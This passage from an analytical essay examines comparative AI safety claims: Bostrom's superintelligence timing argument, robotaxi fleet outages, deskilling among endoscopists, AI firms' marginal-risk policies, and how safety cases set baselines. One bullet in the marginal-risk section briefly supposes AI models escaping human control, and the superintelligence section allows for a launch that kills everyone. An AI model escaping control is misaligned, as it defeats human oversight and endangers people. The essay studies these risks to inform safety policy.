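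The value of waiting also depends on what she would learn in the meantime. A study of how the cars respond to children stepping out between parked vehicles could reveal a fault that she would otherwise discover when a car injures a child. She could also watch a neighbouring city that already uses the same taxis, although not every city can wait for another to go first. If the delay would produce only another year of uneventful test drives, she should probably license a small fleet.

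### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the largest version of the argument against delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch AI far more capable than people, which might cure ageing or kill everyone. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. For a risk of failure x, launching increases life expectancy if:

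(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 percent

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit also applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, many of his results favour waiting, usually for less than ten years.

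Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. If a successful AI launch would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If we also count a trillion people who might live in the future, a reduction of 0.006 points is enough. Bostrom leaves future people to later work, and notes that in 2003 he had shown that making extinction less likely could justify very long delays.

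The other main reply is that a launch that kills everyone can't be undone, while humanity can wait a year and launch later. As Bostrom points out, the people who die during that year can't get their lives back either, but the survivors can still choose whether to launch. Also, a surgical patient decides only for herself, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would be deciding for billions of people with different interests. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

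Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Researchers could test the actual system during the pause, when he expects safety to improve fastest. This gives them a much better reason to wait than the taxi regulator usually has, because a fatal flaw might become apparent only after deployment, when it was too late to act. Bostrom warns that a pause could also push the work towards less careful developers, in which case people would die during the wait and the launch might be no safer.

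## What happens to the comparison as AI spreads?

So far, the driverless fleet's death rate has been compared with that of the drivers it replaces, on the assumption that the rest of the city stays the same. That is reasonable for a few hundred taxis. But once a system is everywhere, its copies can fail on the same day, people may use it for trips they would not otherwise have made, and the humans it replaced may get out of practice. The city as a whole can then end up worse off even if the system beats the human alternative in every one-for-one comparison.

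### Failing on the same day

In a common-cause failure, a single fault makes many copies of a system fail together. In one hypothetical fleet of 1,000 taxis, each taxi has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in traffic on any given day, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, taxis never break down individually, but a bad software update stops them all on one day in 1,000.

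First fleet: 1,000 taxis × 1/1,000 = 1 breakdown a day on average

Second fleet: 1/1,000 × 1,000 taxis = 1 breakdown a day on average

The first fleet would have eight or more breakdowns on the same day only about once in 270 years, while the second would have 1,000 at once about every three years. A tow truck can clear one stuck taxi in half an hour, but 1,000 stuck taxis would block one another, the tow trucks and the ambulances. If the damage grew with the square of the number of taxis stuck at once, the second fleet would do about 500 times as much damage as the first in the long run.

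The second fleet would also probably look better in its first year, because there is a 69 percent chance that the bad day wouldn't have come yet. A year of service provides 365,000 taxi-days of evidence about individual breakdowns, but only 365 days about a shared fault. Kalra and Paddock's formula for proving a fleet safe treats every mile as a separate test, so it can't account for shared faults. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that such faults could invalidate forecasts of this kind. Their examples included a botched update, an overloaded phone network and a power cut that put out the traffic lights.

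### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice, and the power cut caused many cars to send requests at about the same time. The requests piled up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

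A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually get 10. If an outage raises that to 40, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another half an hour. Human drivers may hesitate at an intersection when the traffic lights are out, but they don't all depend on the same remote staff to get through it.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That may overstate the number of cars. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their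 way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

If the patient waiting for that ambulance had died, the death wouldn't have appeared in Waymo's injury figures, which count only crashes in which something touches a Waymo. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each check may well have made one car a little safer, but with a large fleet and a large outage, the checks helped block the streets.

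Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage, and human drivers were stuck too. But Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo has since updated the whole fleet to deal with outages more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, however, its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how large an outage the fleet could now handle.

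Something similar happened in China a few weeks after the hearing. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic and that China suspended new robotaxi licences.

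A weakness shared by every car can also lead a regulator or operator to withdraw the whole fleet. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after they encountered construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city the day after the ban because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. These were sensible precautions, and passengers could find another way to travel. If robotaxis carried most of the city's passengers, stopping them in a storm might do more harm than letting them run. The case for licensing a fleet early depends on being able to withdraw it, which becomes harder as people come to rely on it.

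Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake or fire. One precaution is to divide the city between two companies with unrelated software. In the invented example, the worst day would then strand 500 taxis instead of 1,000, but such days would come twice as often. The split helps only if the two fleets don't depend on the same phone network. Smith also wants developers and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

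### Trips that nobody would have made

Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so each mile they drive causes 0.18 times as many. A Waymo mile that replaces a human mile prevents most of an average mile's harm. One that replaces nothing, because the passenger would have stayed at home, adds 0.18 of it. For the whole fleet:

Change in injury crashes = fleet miles × human rate × (0.18 − share of fleet miles that replace human driving)

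So injury crashes rise only if less than 18 percent of the fleet's miles replace human driving.

The threshold that Waymo gives in its FAQ, an increase of more than 80 percent in overall driving, doesn't match this rule. Suppose people in a region drive 10 billion miles a year, and a fleet then adds 100 million, of which only 10 million replace human driving. At Waymo's published rates:

Injury crashes caused: 100 × 0.67 = 67

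Injury crashes prevented: 10 × 3.77 ≈ 38

There are 29 more injury crashes a year, although total driving has risen by only 0.9 percent. The 18 percent rule works for a fleet of any size. Waymo's threshold is right if the fleet drives as many miles as everyone in the region did before it arrived, but it is far too high for a small fleet and would be too low for one that had replaced all human driving.

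The rule still leaves Waymo a wide margin. Nearly half its miles in California carry no passenger. If none of those empty miles replaced human driving, at least 36 percent of the miles with passengers would have to replace it to meet the threshold of 18 percent of all miles. That seems likely for a service people use much as they use Uber, though trips by passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken the bus count as new driving. The margin is also narrower for deaths. If Waymo reduces fatal crashes by 67 percent, as its two known cases very roughly suggest, the threshold rises to 33 percent of all its miles.

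Waymo cites studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total driving. That could happen if strangers were willing to share rides, but cheap private rides would probably increase it. Similarly, an army that finds it easier to order strikes when none of its own soldiers are at risk will probably order more of them.

### People get out of practice

AI can also make the human alternative worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to suggest this for patient care. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three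 months after.

Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

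It may do, but the study can't establish that the software caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should increase it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed.

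Even if the whole effect is real, patients may still be better off with the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which software raised the detection rate by 8 points, from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If the Polish doctors gained 8 points with it and lost 6 without it, the software would have to be off for most examinations before patients did worse on average than they used to:

8 ÷ (8 + 6) ≈ 57 percent of examinations

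But Budzyń and colleagues raise a possibility that would weaken the trial evidence. If doctors in those trials had already lost skill through using the software, their unaided results made it look better than it was. In the extreme case, 6 of the 8 points would be lost skill and only 2 would be real improvement. The software would then do harm overall if it were off for more than a quarter of examinations:

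2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 percent

Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without knowing which trials used doctors who had already worked with the software. Researchers could test this by including doctors who had never used the software.

Lost skill also makes a comparative standard easier to pass. A new program that found adenomas in 25 percent of the Polish patients would beat the doctors' detection rate after the software arrived, but not their rate before it. A regulator who compared the program only with today's doctors would approve a system worse than the care patients had in 2021.

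On the roads, the human average could move the other way. In the regulator's city, human drivers kill an average of 1.0 people per 100 million miles, and sober drivers kill 0.7. If every drunk driver switched to the taxis, the human average would improve to 0.7. With the fleet at 0.6, its advantage would shrink from 40 percent to 14 percent because the taxis had taken drunk drivers off the road. Over a longer period, people who seldom drive may become worse at it. Smith quotes a US government advisory committee that recommended studying how a loss of skill or labour would affect evacuations.

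### When the alternative is another AI

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models often judge them by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only what he could find in a library, its marginal risk is small. This is the same counterfactual the regulator uses, and it is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the poisoner's alternative is a rival company's model.

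In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Companies revise these policies often, so the table describes them only as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | What its policy said about other models |
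|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| **OpenAI** | It could adjust its safeguards in the same situation if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. |
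| **Google DeepMind** | It might relax its security if publicly available models with weaker security were about as capable. |
| **Meta** | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| **Microsoft and Amazon** | They considered how much a model added to tools already available, which for Microsoft included models that anyone can download. |

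The case for such clauses is serious. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a company that blocks the same requests may protect nobody, while its safeguards cost money and sometimes turn away honest users. Strict safeguards could also drive customers to a less careful company, so that more people use the worse product. Williams and colleagues accept the basic intuition, but note that a reputation for safety can also win customers.

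Their doubts are mostly about whether a company could know that it was in this situation. It would have to establish what the rival's model can do, although companies struggle to measure even their own. It would also have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, when some are secret. And it would need to show that matching them adds little harm, which depends on the kind of harm:

- **Deliberate misuse.** The total stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist may simply use the most famous model.
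- **Accidents.** Bad medical advice harms more people if more people receive it. A rival's careless chatbot with a million users is no excuse for exposing another 100 million.
- **Loss of control.** If each of two models has a separate 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent.

The argument can also excuse everyone at once. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each owner can truthfully say the man would have fallen ill even without exposure at that owner's mine. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway.

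### How small steps add up

Suppose each new model may be up to 5 percent riskier than the last one released, a difference too small for most people to notice. After 14 releases the risk has nearly doubled, and the fifteenth takes it past double:

1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

If six companies each release two models a year, and each model is 5 percent riskier than the last one released by any of them, the risk doubles within 15 months. After 50 releases it is more than 11 times the original, even though every release passed the comparison. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. None of the six policies specifies 5 percent, but words such as "small" and "meaningfully" could allow increases of about that size.

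Standards can also fall in one step if every company measures its safeguards against those of a single reckless one. Suppose a careful company's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop only half. The careful company could lower its own figure to 51 percent and still be more protective than the rival, but it would let through 49 times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI's policy also required that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk. That condition provided most of the protection, but it is the hardest to check.

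Medical trials can drift in the same way when each new treatment only has to be not much worse than the last. Statisticians call this "biocreep". The Swedish breast-screening trial allowed 20 percent more interval cancers. Four successive systems that each used up the whole allowance would double the rate:

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07

That is very unlikely, because a system that really was 20 percent worse would pass such a trial only about one time in 40. Smaller losses are harder to prevent. In the invented trial with a million women in each group, the AI missed 10 percent more cancers than the doctors and still passed. Eight rounds of such losses would also double the number missed. Trials allow this drift but don't cause it, and it won't happen if new systems are usually better than old ones. Trials also measure both sides of the comparison, whereas an AI company has to guess at much of what its rival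 has done.

### A fixed reference point

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with the same baseline, such as the models available in 2023 or the first treatment shown to work better than no treatment. If the limit is 5 percent above that baseline, a first release that is 5 percent riskier passes, but a second that is 5 percent riskier than the first fails because it is 10.25 percent above the baseline. For doctors who use AI, the baseline could be their detection rate before they started using the software.

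A limit on total risk serves the same purpose without a comparator. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a stated limit makes any weakening of a company's commitments visible. They scored 12 companies' policies, and none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. They also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat. But nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to know whether a model meets a numerical limit, which is why companies turned to marginal risk.

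Another remedy is to change which rival an AI system is compared with. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Each improvement then raises the standard for the next system, whereas a clause tied to the least careful rival can only lower it. AI companies would object that one firm's expensive safeguard could become mandatory for every firm, including those whose models don't need it.

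A fixed reference point has a drawback too, because it goes out of date. A company judged in 2027 against the models of 2023 might have to maintain safeguards that no longer protect anyone. Comparing a model with today's rivals is the right way to predict how much risk one more release will add, but a fixed point is better for limiting the total risk from all releases. If ten companies each take a separate 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent would limit each company to about 0.1 percent, and someone outside the ten companies would have to add up the risks.

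## How should a safety case state and defend its baseline?

A developer who wants credit for being safer than the alternative has to name that alternative in a document that a regulator can check. In many dangerous industries, that document is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and AI companies have since adopted the idea.

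### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this taxi fleet is acceptably safe in this city". The evidence is facts such as test results and crash records. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and it is the part developers most easily leave out. A good record over 271 million miles supports a claim about next year's taxis only if somebody shows that next year's software, streets and weather will be similar enough to those in the record.

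A safety case's main claim can be absolute (the risk is below some limit) or comparative (the risk is no greater than that of some alternative). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a comparative claim a "marginal safety claim" and recommends it when nobody can quantify absolute safety.

A comparative claim spares the developer from defending an absolute limit on risk, but somebody has to measure the baseline's risk. Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases. They found that comparative claims often set no numerical threshold and rest on a baseline whose safety nobody has established. A regulator learns very little from "no worse than the current process" if nobody has ever checked that process's safety.

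### Three older rules

Engineers used both kinds of claim long before AI. The French rule GAMAB is comparative, requiring a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents GAMAB alongside positive risk balance as a way to judge automated cars. Positive risk balance always compares the car with human drivers, whereas under GAMAB the existing system could be another company's robotaxi. Because GAMAB requires the new system to be as good only overall, it may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

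The British rule ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit, as *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) explains. In effect, the baseline is a safer version of the same system. Suppose a better sensor would cost the taxi company $1 million a year and prevent one death every two years. The company would be spending $2 million per death prevented, far below the $13.7 million at which the US transport department valued preventing a death in 2024. It would have to fit the sensor, even though its fleet already kills fewer people than human drivers do. It could refuse a sensor that cost $500 million per death prevented.

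A very dangerous product could meet the standard of risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) if nobody could cheaply make it safer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore also requires the remaining risk to be tolerable.

Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule used on European railways, limits the risk to each individual, as Global Railway Review explains. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which the railway standard puts at 20 per 100,000 a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. American roads are nowhere near this limit:

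39,345 deaths in 2024 ÷ 340 million people ≈ 11.6 per 100,000

If automated cars replaced every driver and cut deaths by 90 percent, the death rate would be about 1.2 per 100,000 people. The cars would narrowly fail a strict limit, although they would save about 35,000 lives a year. Such a limit suits railways, which can meet it, but for cars it works better as a long-term target than as a condition for a licence.

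### Comparison without a right answer

Sometimes nobody can say how often the existing process goes wrong, because there is no agreed right answer to check it against. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for this situation, in which the developer runs the AI system and the comparator on the same task, shows that any shortfall is smaller than a margin, and explains why the comparator is a fair one. The developer can't measure accuracy directly, so the pattern uses indirect evidence, such as whether the system gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, how it performs on controlled tests, how it handles attempts to trick it, and what experts think of the results.

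Lee and colleagues use the example of a government office that buys goods and services. Two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two. The developers gave it the scoring rules but no past decisions, because a model trained on those decisions would have agreed with the human reviewers partly by imitating them. On 200 synthetic bids, the two humans were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time and the AI–human pair 2.8 percent. Lee and colleagues concluded that the office could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

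The numbers don't support so firm a conclusion. Lee and colleagues set a threshold of 5 percent, but they compared it with the AI–human pair's own rate of 2.8 percent. That is a test of an absolute claim. For the comparative claim, the margin has to apply to the difference between the pairs. If we treat each figure as a share of 200 independent bids, the calculation from the screening trials gives:

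Difference: 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2 percentage points

Upper limit: −0.2 + 3.3 = 3.1 percentage points

The true rate of inconsistency could therefore have doubled, though the range might be somewhat narrower because both pairs scored the same bids. The AI would still pass with a margin of 5 points, but that margin would allow inconsistency to rise from 3 percent to 8 percent. For the AI to pass with a margin of 1 point, the office would need about 1,500 bids.

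The main problem is that agreement is a poor measure of safety, and a larger trial would not fix that. Suppose that each reviewer makes the wrong decision on 20 of every 1,000 bids. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 39 bids and make the same mistake on only 0.4. If the AI instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the human, the two never disagree, but they get 20 bids wrong without anyone noticing, 50 times as many as before. The office employs two reviewers so that one can catch the other's errors, which it finds when they disagree, so a fall in inconsistency could mean that the process has become less safe.

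Measuring agreement is still useful to the office. If two reviewers reach opposite decisions, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement is a warning. Less disagreement also means less work for whoever settles disputes. But because the bids were synthetic, the researchers could have planted known faults in them, such as a missing safety certificate, and counted how many each pair missed. That would have given them right answers to check at least part of the reviewers' work against. Developers of diagnostic software can likewise test it on scans from patients whose cancer a later biopsy confirmed, instead of counting how often it agrees with a radiologist.

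### Unreasonable risk

Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, calls a risk unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that people often assume a car with a positive risk balance meets this definition.

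Showing that a system causes less total harm than human operators may not be enough, because engineers and regulators mostly look for unreasonable risks one at a time. One driver-assistance system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its developer had programmed it to. NHTSA treated this as a safety defect, and the manufacturer had to recall the cars. Evidence that the system reduced crashes overall would not have made it reasonable to automate a traffic violation.

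A car can also be too dangerous overall even if each of its hazards seems acceptable. Suppose engineers find 100 hazards, each causing 0.02 deaths per 100 million miles, and judge each one small enough to accept. Together they cause two deaths per 100 million miles, twice the rate of the average driver in the regulator's city. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require anyone to add up the hazards. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends it. But UL 4600 lets the developer decide what "safe" means in its own safety case, so a regulator who accepts the standard still has to examine the baseline.

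A safety case therefore needs both tests. A new car's total risk would be hard to call reasonable if the drivers it replaced would have done less harm. But even if the car does less harm overall, the company has no excuse for leaving a fault it could easily repair.

### Why Waymo separates release from the crash record

Waymo says that it uses its safety case, not its published crash comparison, to decide whether a new software version is "safe enough" to release, and that the crash record later helps to validate that process. This order is sensible because a new version has no crash record on the day of its release, and Waymo's 271 million miles come from earlier versions.

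*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2026) lists 12 criteria for release. They include predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour around vulnerable road users, and "impeded progress", which covers harm that the crash comparison misses, such as a delayed ambulance. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favaro, who was managing Waymo's safety case at the time, writes that the company reassesses the risks when it enters a new city or uses a new vehicle. She also says that the dangers automation removes, such as drunk driving, have to be balanced against the new ones it creates.

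Outsiders can check the crash comparison much more easily than the decision to release. Anyone can recalculate Waymo's crash rates from public data, but a safety case contains far more detail than companies usually disclose. A regulator could use crash data to test the safety case by asking for the predicted crash rate before each release and comparing it with the actual rate. If a company's predictions kept proving accurate, the regulator would have good reason to trust the next one.

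### Conditions beyond total harm

In their earlier paper on net risk, Koopman and Widen call positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They would require an automated vehicle to meet six conditions:

- It does less harm than human drivers in similar conditions, with similar safety equipment.
- It transfers as little risk as possible between groups, and no net risk to vulnerable people.
- It almost never drives negligently, and it is good at avoiding other drivers' mistakes.
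- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours is free of unreasonable risk or meets ALARP.
- Its developer deals with ethical problems, including transparency and accountability.

The last condition rules out using a person as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine's failure because they were nearest to it. Koopman and Widen give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver received probation after a plea deal. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had found serious problems with its safety culture.

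The list makes it harder for a company to hide a serious fault behind a good average. But if every condition is a veto, a regulator might have to refuse a fleet that would save four lives a year just because its developer skipped part of a standard. Following a standard is evidence of careful work, and that evidence matters most before the fleet has a driving record. A regulator could reasonably set a deadline for fixing a breach of the standard, but should stop the service at once if its vehicles tend to hit children near school buses. The safety case should specify in advance the consequence of each kind of failure.

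Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues extend the method to ethics in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2024). The main claim to be defended is that using the system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Four arguments support it, covering benefits, harms, human autonomy and justice, and transparency helps others check them. The justice argument is the most useful addition to a comparative case because it requires the developer to show that the benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected. If a fleet saves passengers but kills more cyclists, the company has to justify that to the cyclists, and a lower total number of deaths isn't enough. Fairness has no unit like deaths per mile, though, so this part of the case depends heavily on who judges it and whether the cyclists have a say.

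### A worked outline

A comparative safety case that takes account of these problems could have seven parts:

1. Name the comparator and explain why it is the realistic alternative. If people disagree about that, give the result for each plausible one.
2. Match the conditions, such as roads, patients and equipment, and list the differences that remain.
3. Set the margin before seeing the results, and say what benefit justifies it.
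4. Report results for groups chosen in advance.
5. Add absolute limits that a good average cannot offset.
6. Limit the harm that a single shared fault could do.
7. Say when to measure the baseline again, and what result would withdraw the claim.

Groups can include places as well as kinds of people. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That concentration might reflect how many emergencies happen there, but a citywide total would not have shown it.

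For shared faults, the safety case can limit how many vehicles receive new software at once. The regulator's fleet drives about 2.7 million miles a day. Suppose a bad update causes a serious crash every 100,000 miles, and the company needs a day to notice and withdraw it. There will be about 27 crashes if every taxi has the update, but only one or two if 5 percent have it.

The rule for withdrawing the claim needs a measure that responds quickly. Suppose the company says its fleet will kill six people a year and promises to withdraw the claim if ten or more die in a year. If the fleet is as safe as claimed, it will still reach that limit by chance in about 8 percent of years. If it is as dangerous as human drivers, who would kill ten a year, it will stay below the limit in about 46 percent of years. Injury crashes are a better trigger because they are more frequent. At Waymo's published rate,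 a fleet of this size would have about 13 a week, so a doubling would be clear within a month.

The table fills in the outline for three systems. The robotaxi limits are illustrative, and the screening margin comes from the Swedish trial.

| Part of the case | Robotaxi | Breast-screening software | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparator** | The drivers it would replace, with sober drivers as a second test | Two radiologists, or one where that is normal | Well-trained troops, or remote operators with the same sensors |
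| **Matched conditions** | Same streets, hours and age of vehicle | Random assignment of women | Same kind of mission, but no public records to match |
| **Margin** | Injury crashes at least 50 percent lower | Interval cancers no more than 20 percent higher | No reliable human rate to set it against |
| **Groups** | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, neighbourhoods | Age, breast density, ethnicity | Children, other civilians, men whom troops might mistake for fighters |
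| **Absolute limits** | A maximum rate of passing stopped school buses | A maximum share of healthy women called back | The laws of war, in every attack |
| **Shared faults** | Updates go to 5 percent of cars first | A test on stored scans before each update | Limits on the number of weapons, their area and their hours of use |
| **New baseline** | Every year, as human drivers and their cars change | Every year, with a test of radiologists working unaided | After each operation, as the enemy adapts |
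| **Withdrawal** | Injury crashes double | Screening finds far fewer cancers than expected | Civilian deaths exceed the human rate, which nobody knows |

Waymo could complete most of the robotaxi column from data it already has, though matching hours and vehicle age would take more work. The Swedish trial fills much of the screening column, but not the longer-term effects on deaths and radiologists' skill. In the weapon's column, an army can write down the absolute limits and restrict where the weapon operates. But it lacks evidence for the rows that would support a claim that the weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Simulations alone can't supply that evidence, because the developer decides how often simulated civilians appear and how they behave.

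A military could instead make a narrower claim. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a warship, in waters the crew has checked for civilian traffic, could have an absolute safety case, which doesn't compare the gun with a human soldier. Lee and colleagues call this a constrained claim because it holds only within stated limits.

An army could support the comparative claim by running the weapon's software on recordings of past operations. Investigators could establish who was present, then count the civilians the soldiers attacked and those the software would have attacked. The recordings would have to include occasions when soldiers held their fire. The test couldn't show how enemies would behave once they knew they were facing a machine. But it would put no civilians at risk, and an army that already has the recordings could start testing before it deployed the weapon.
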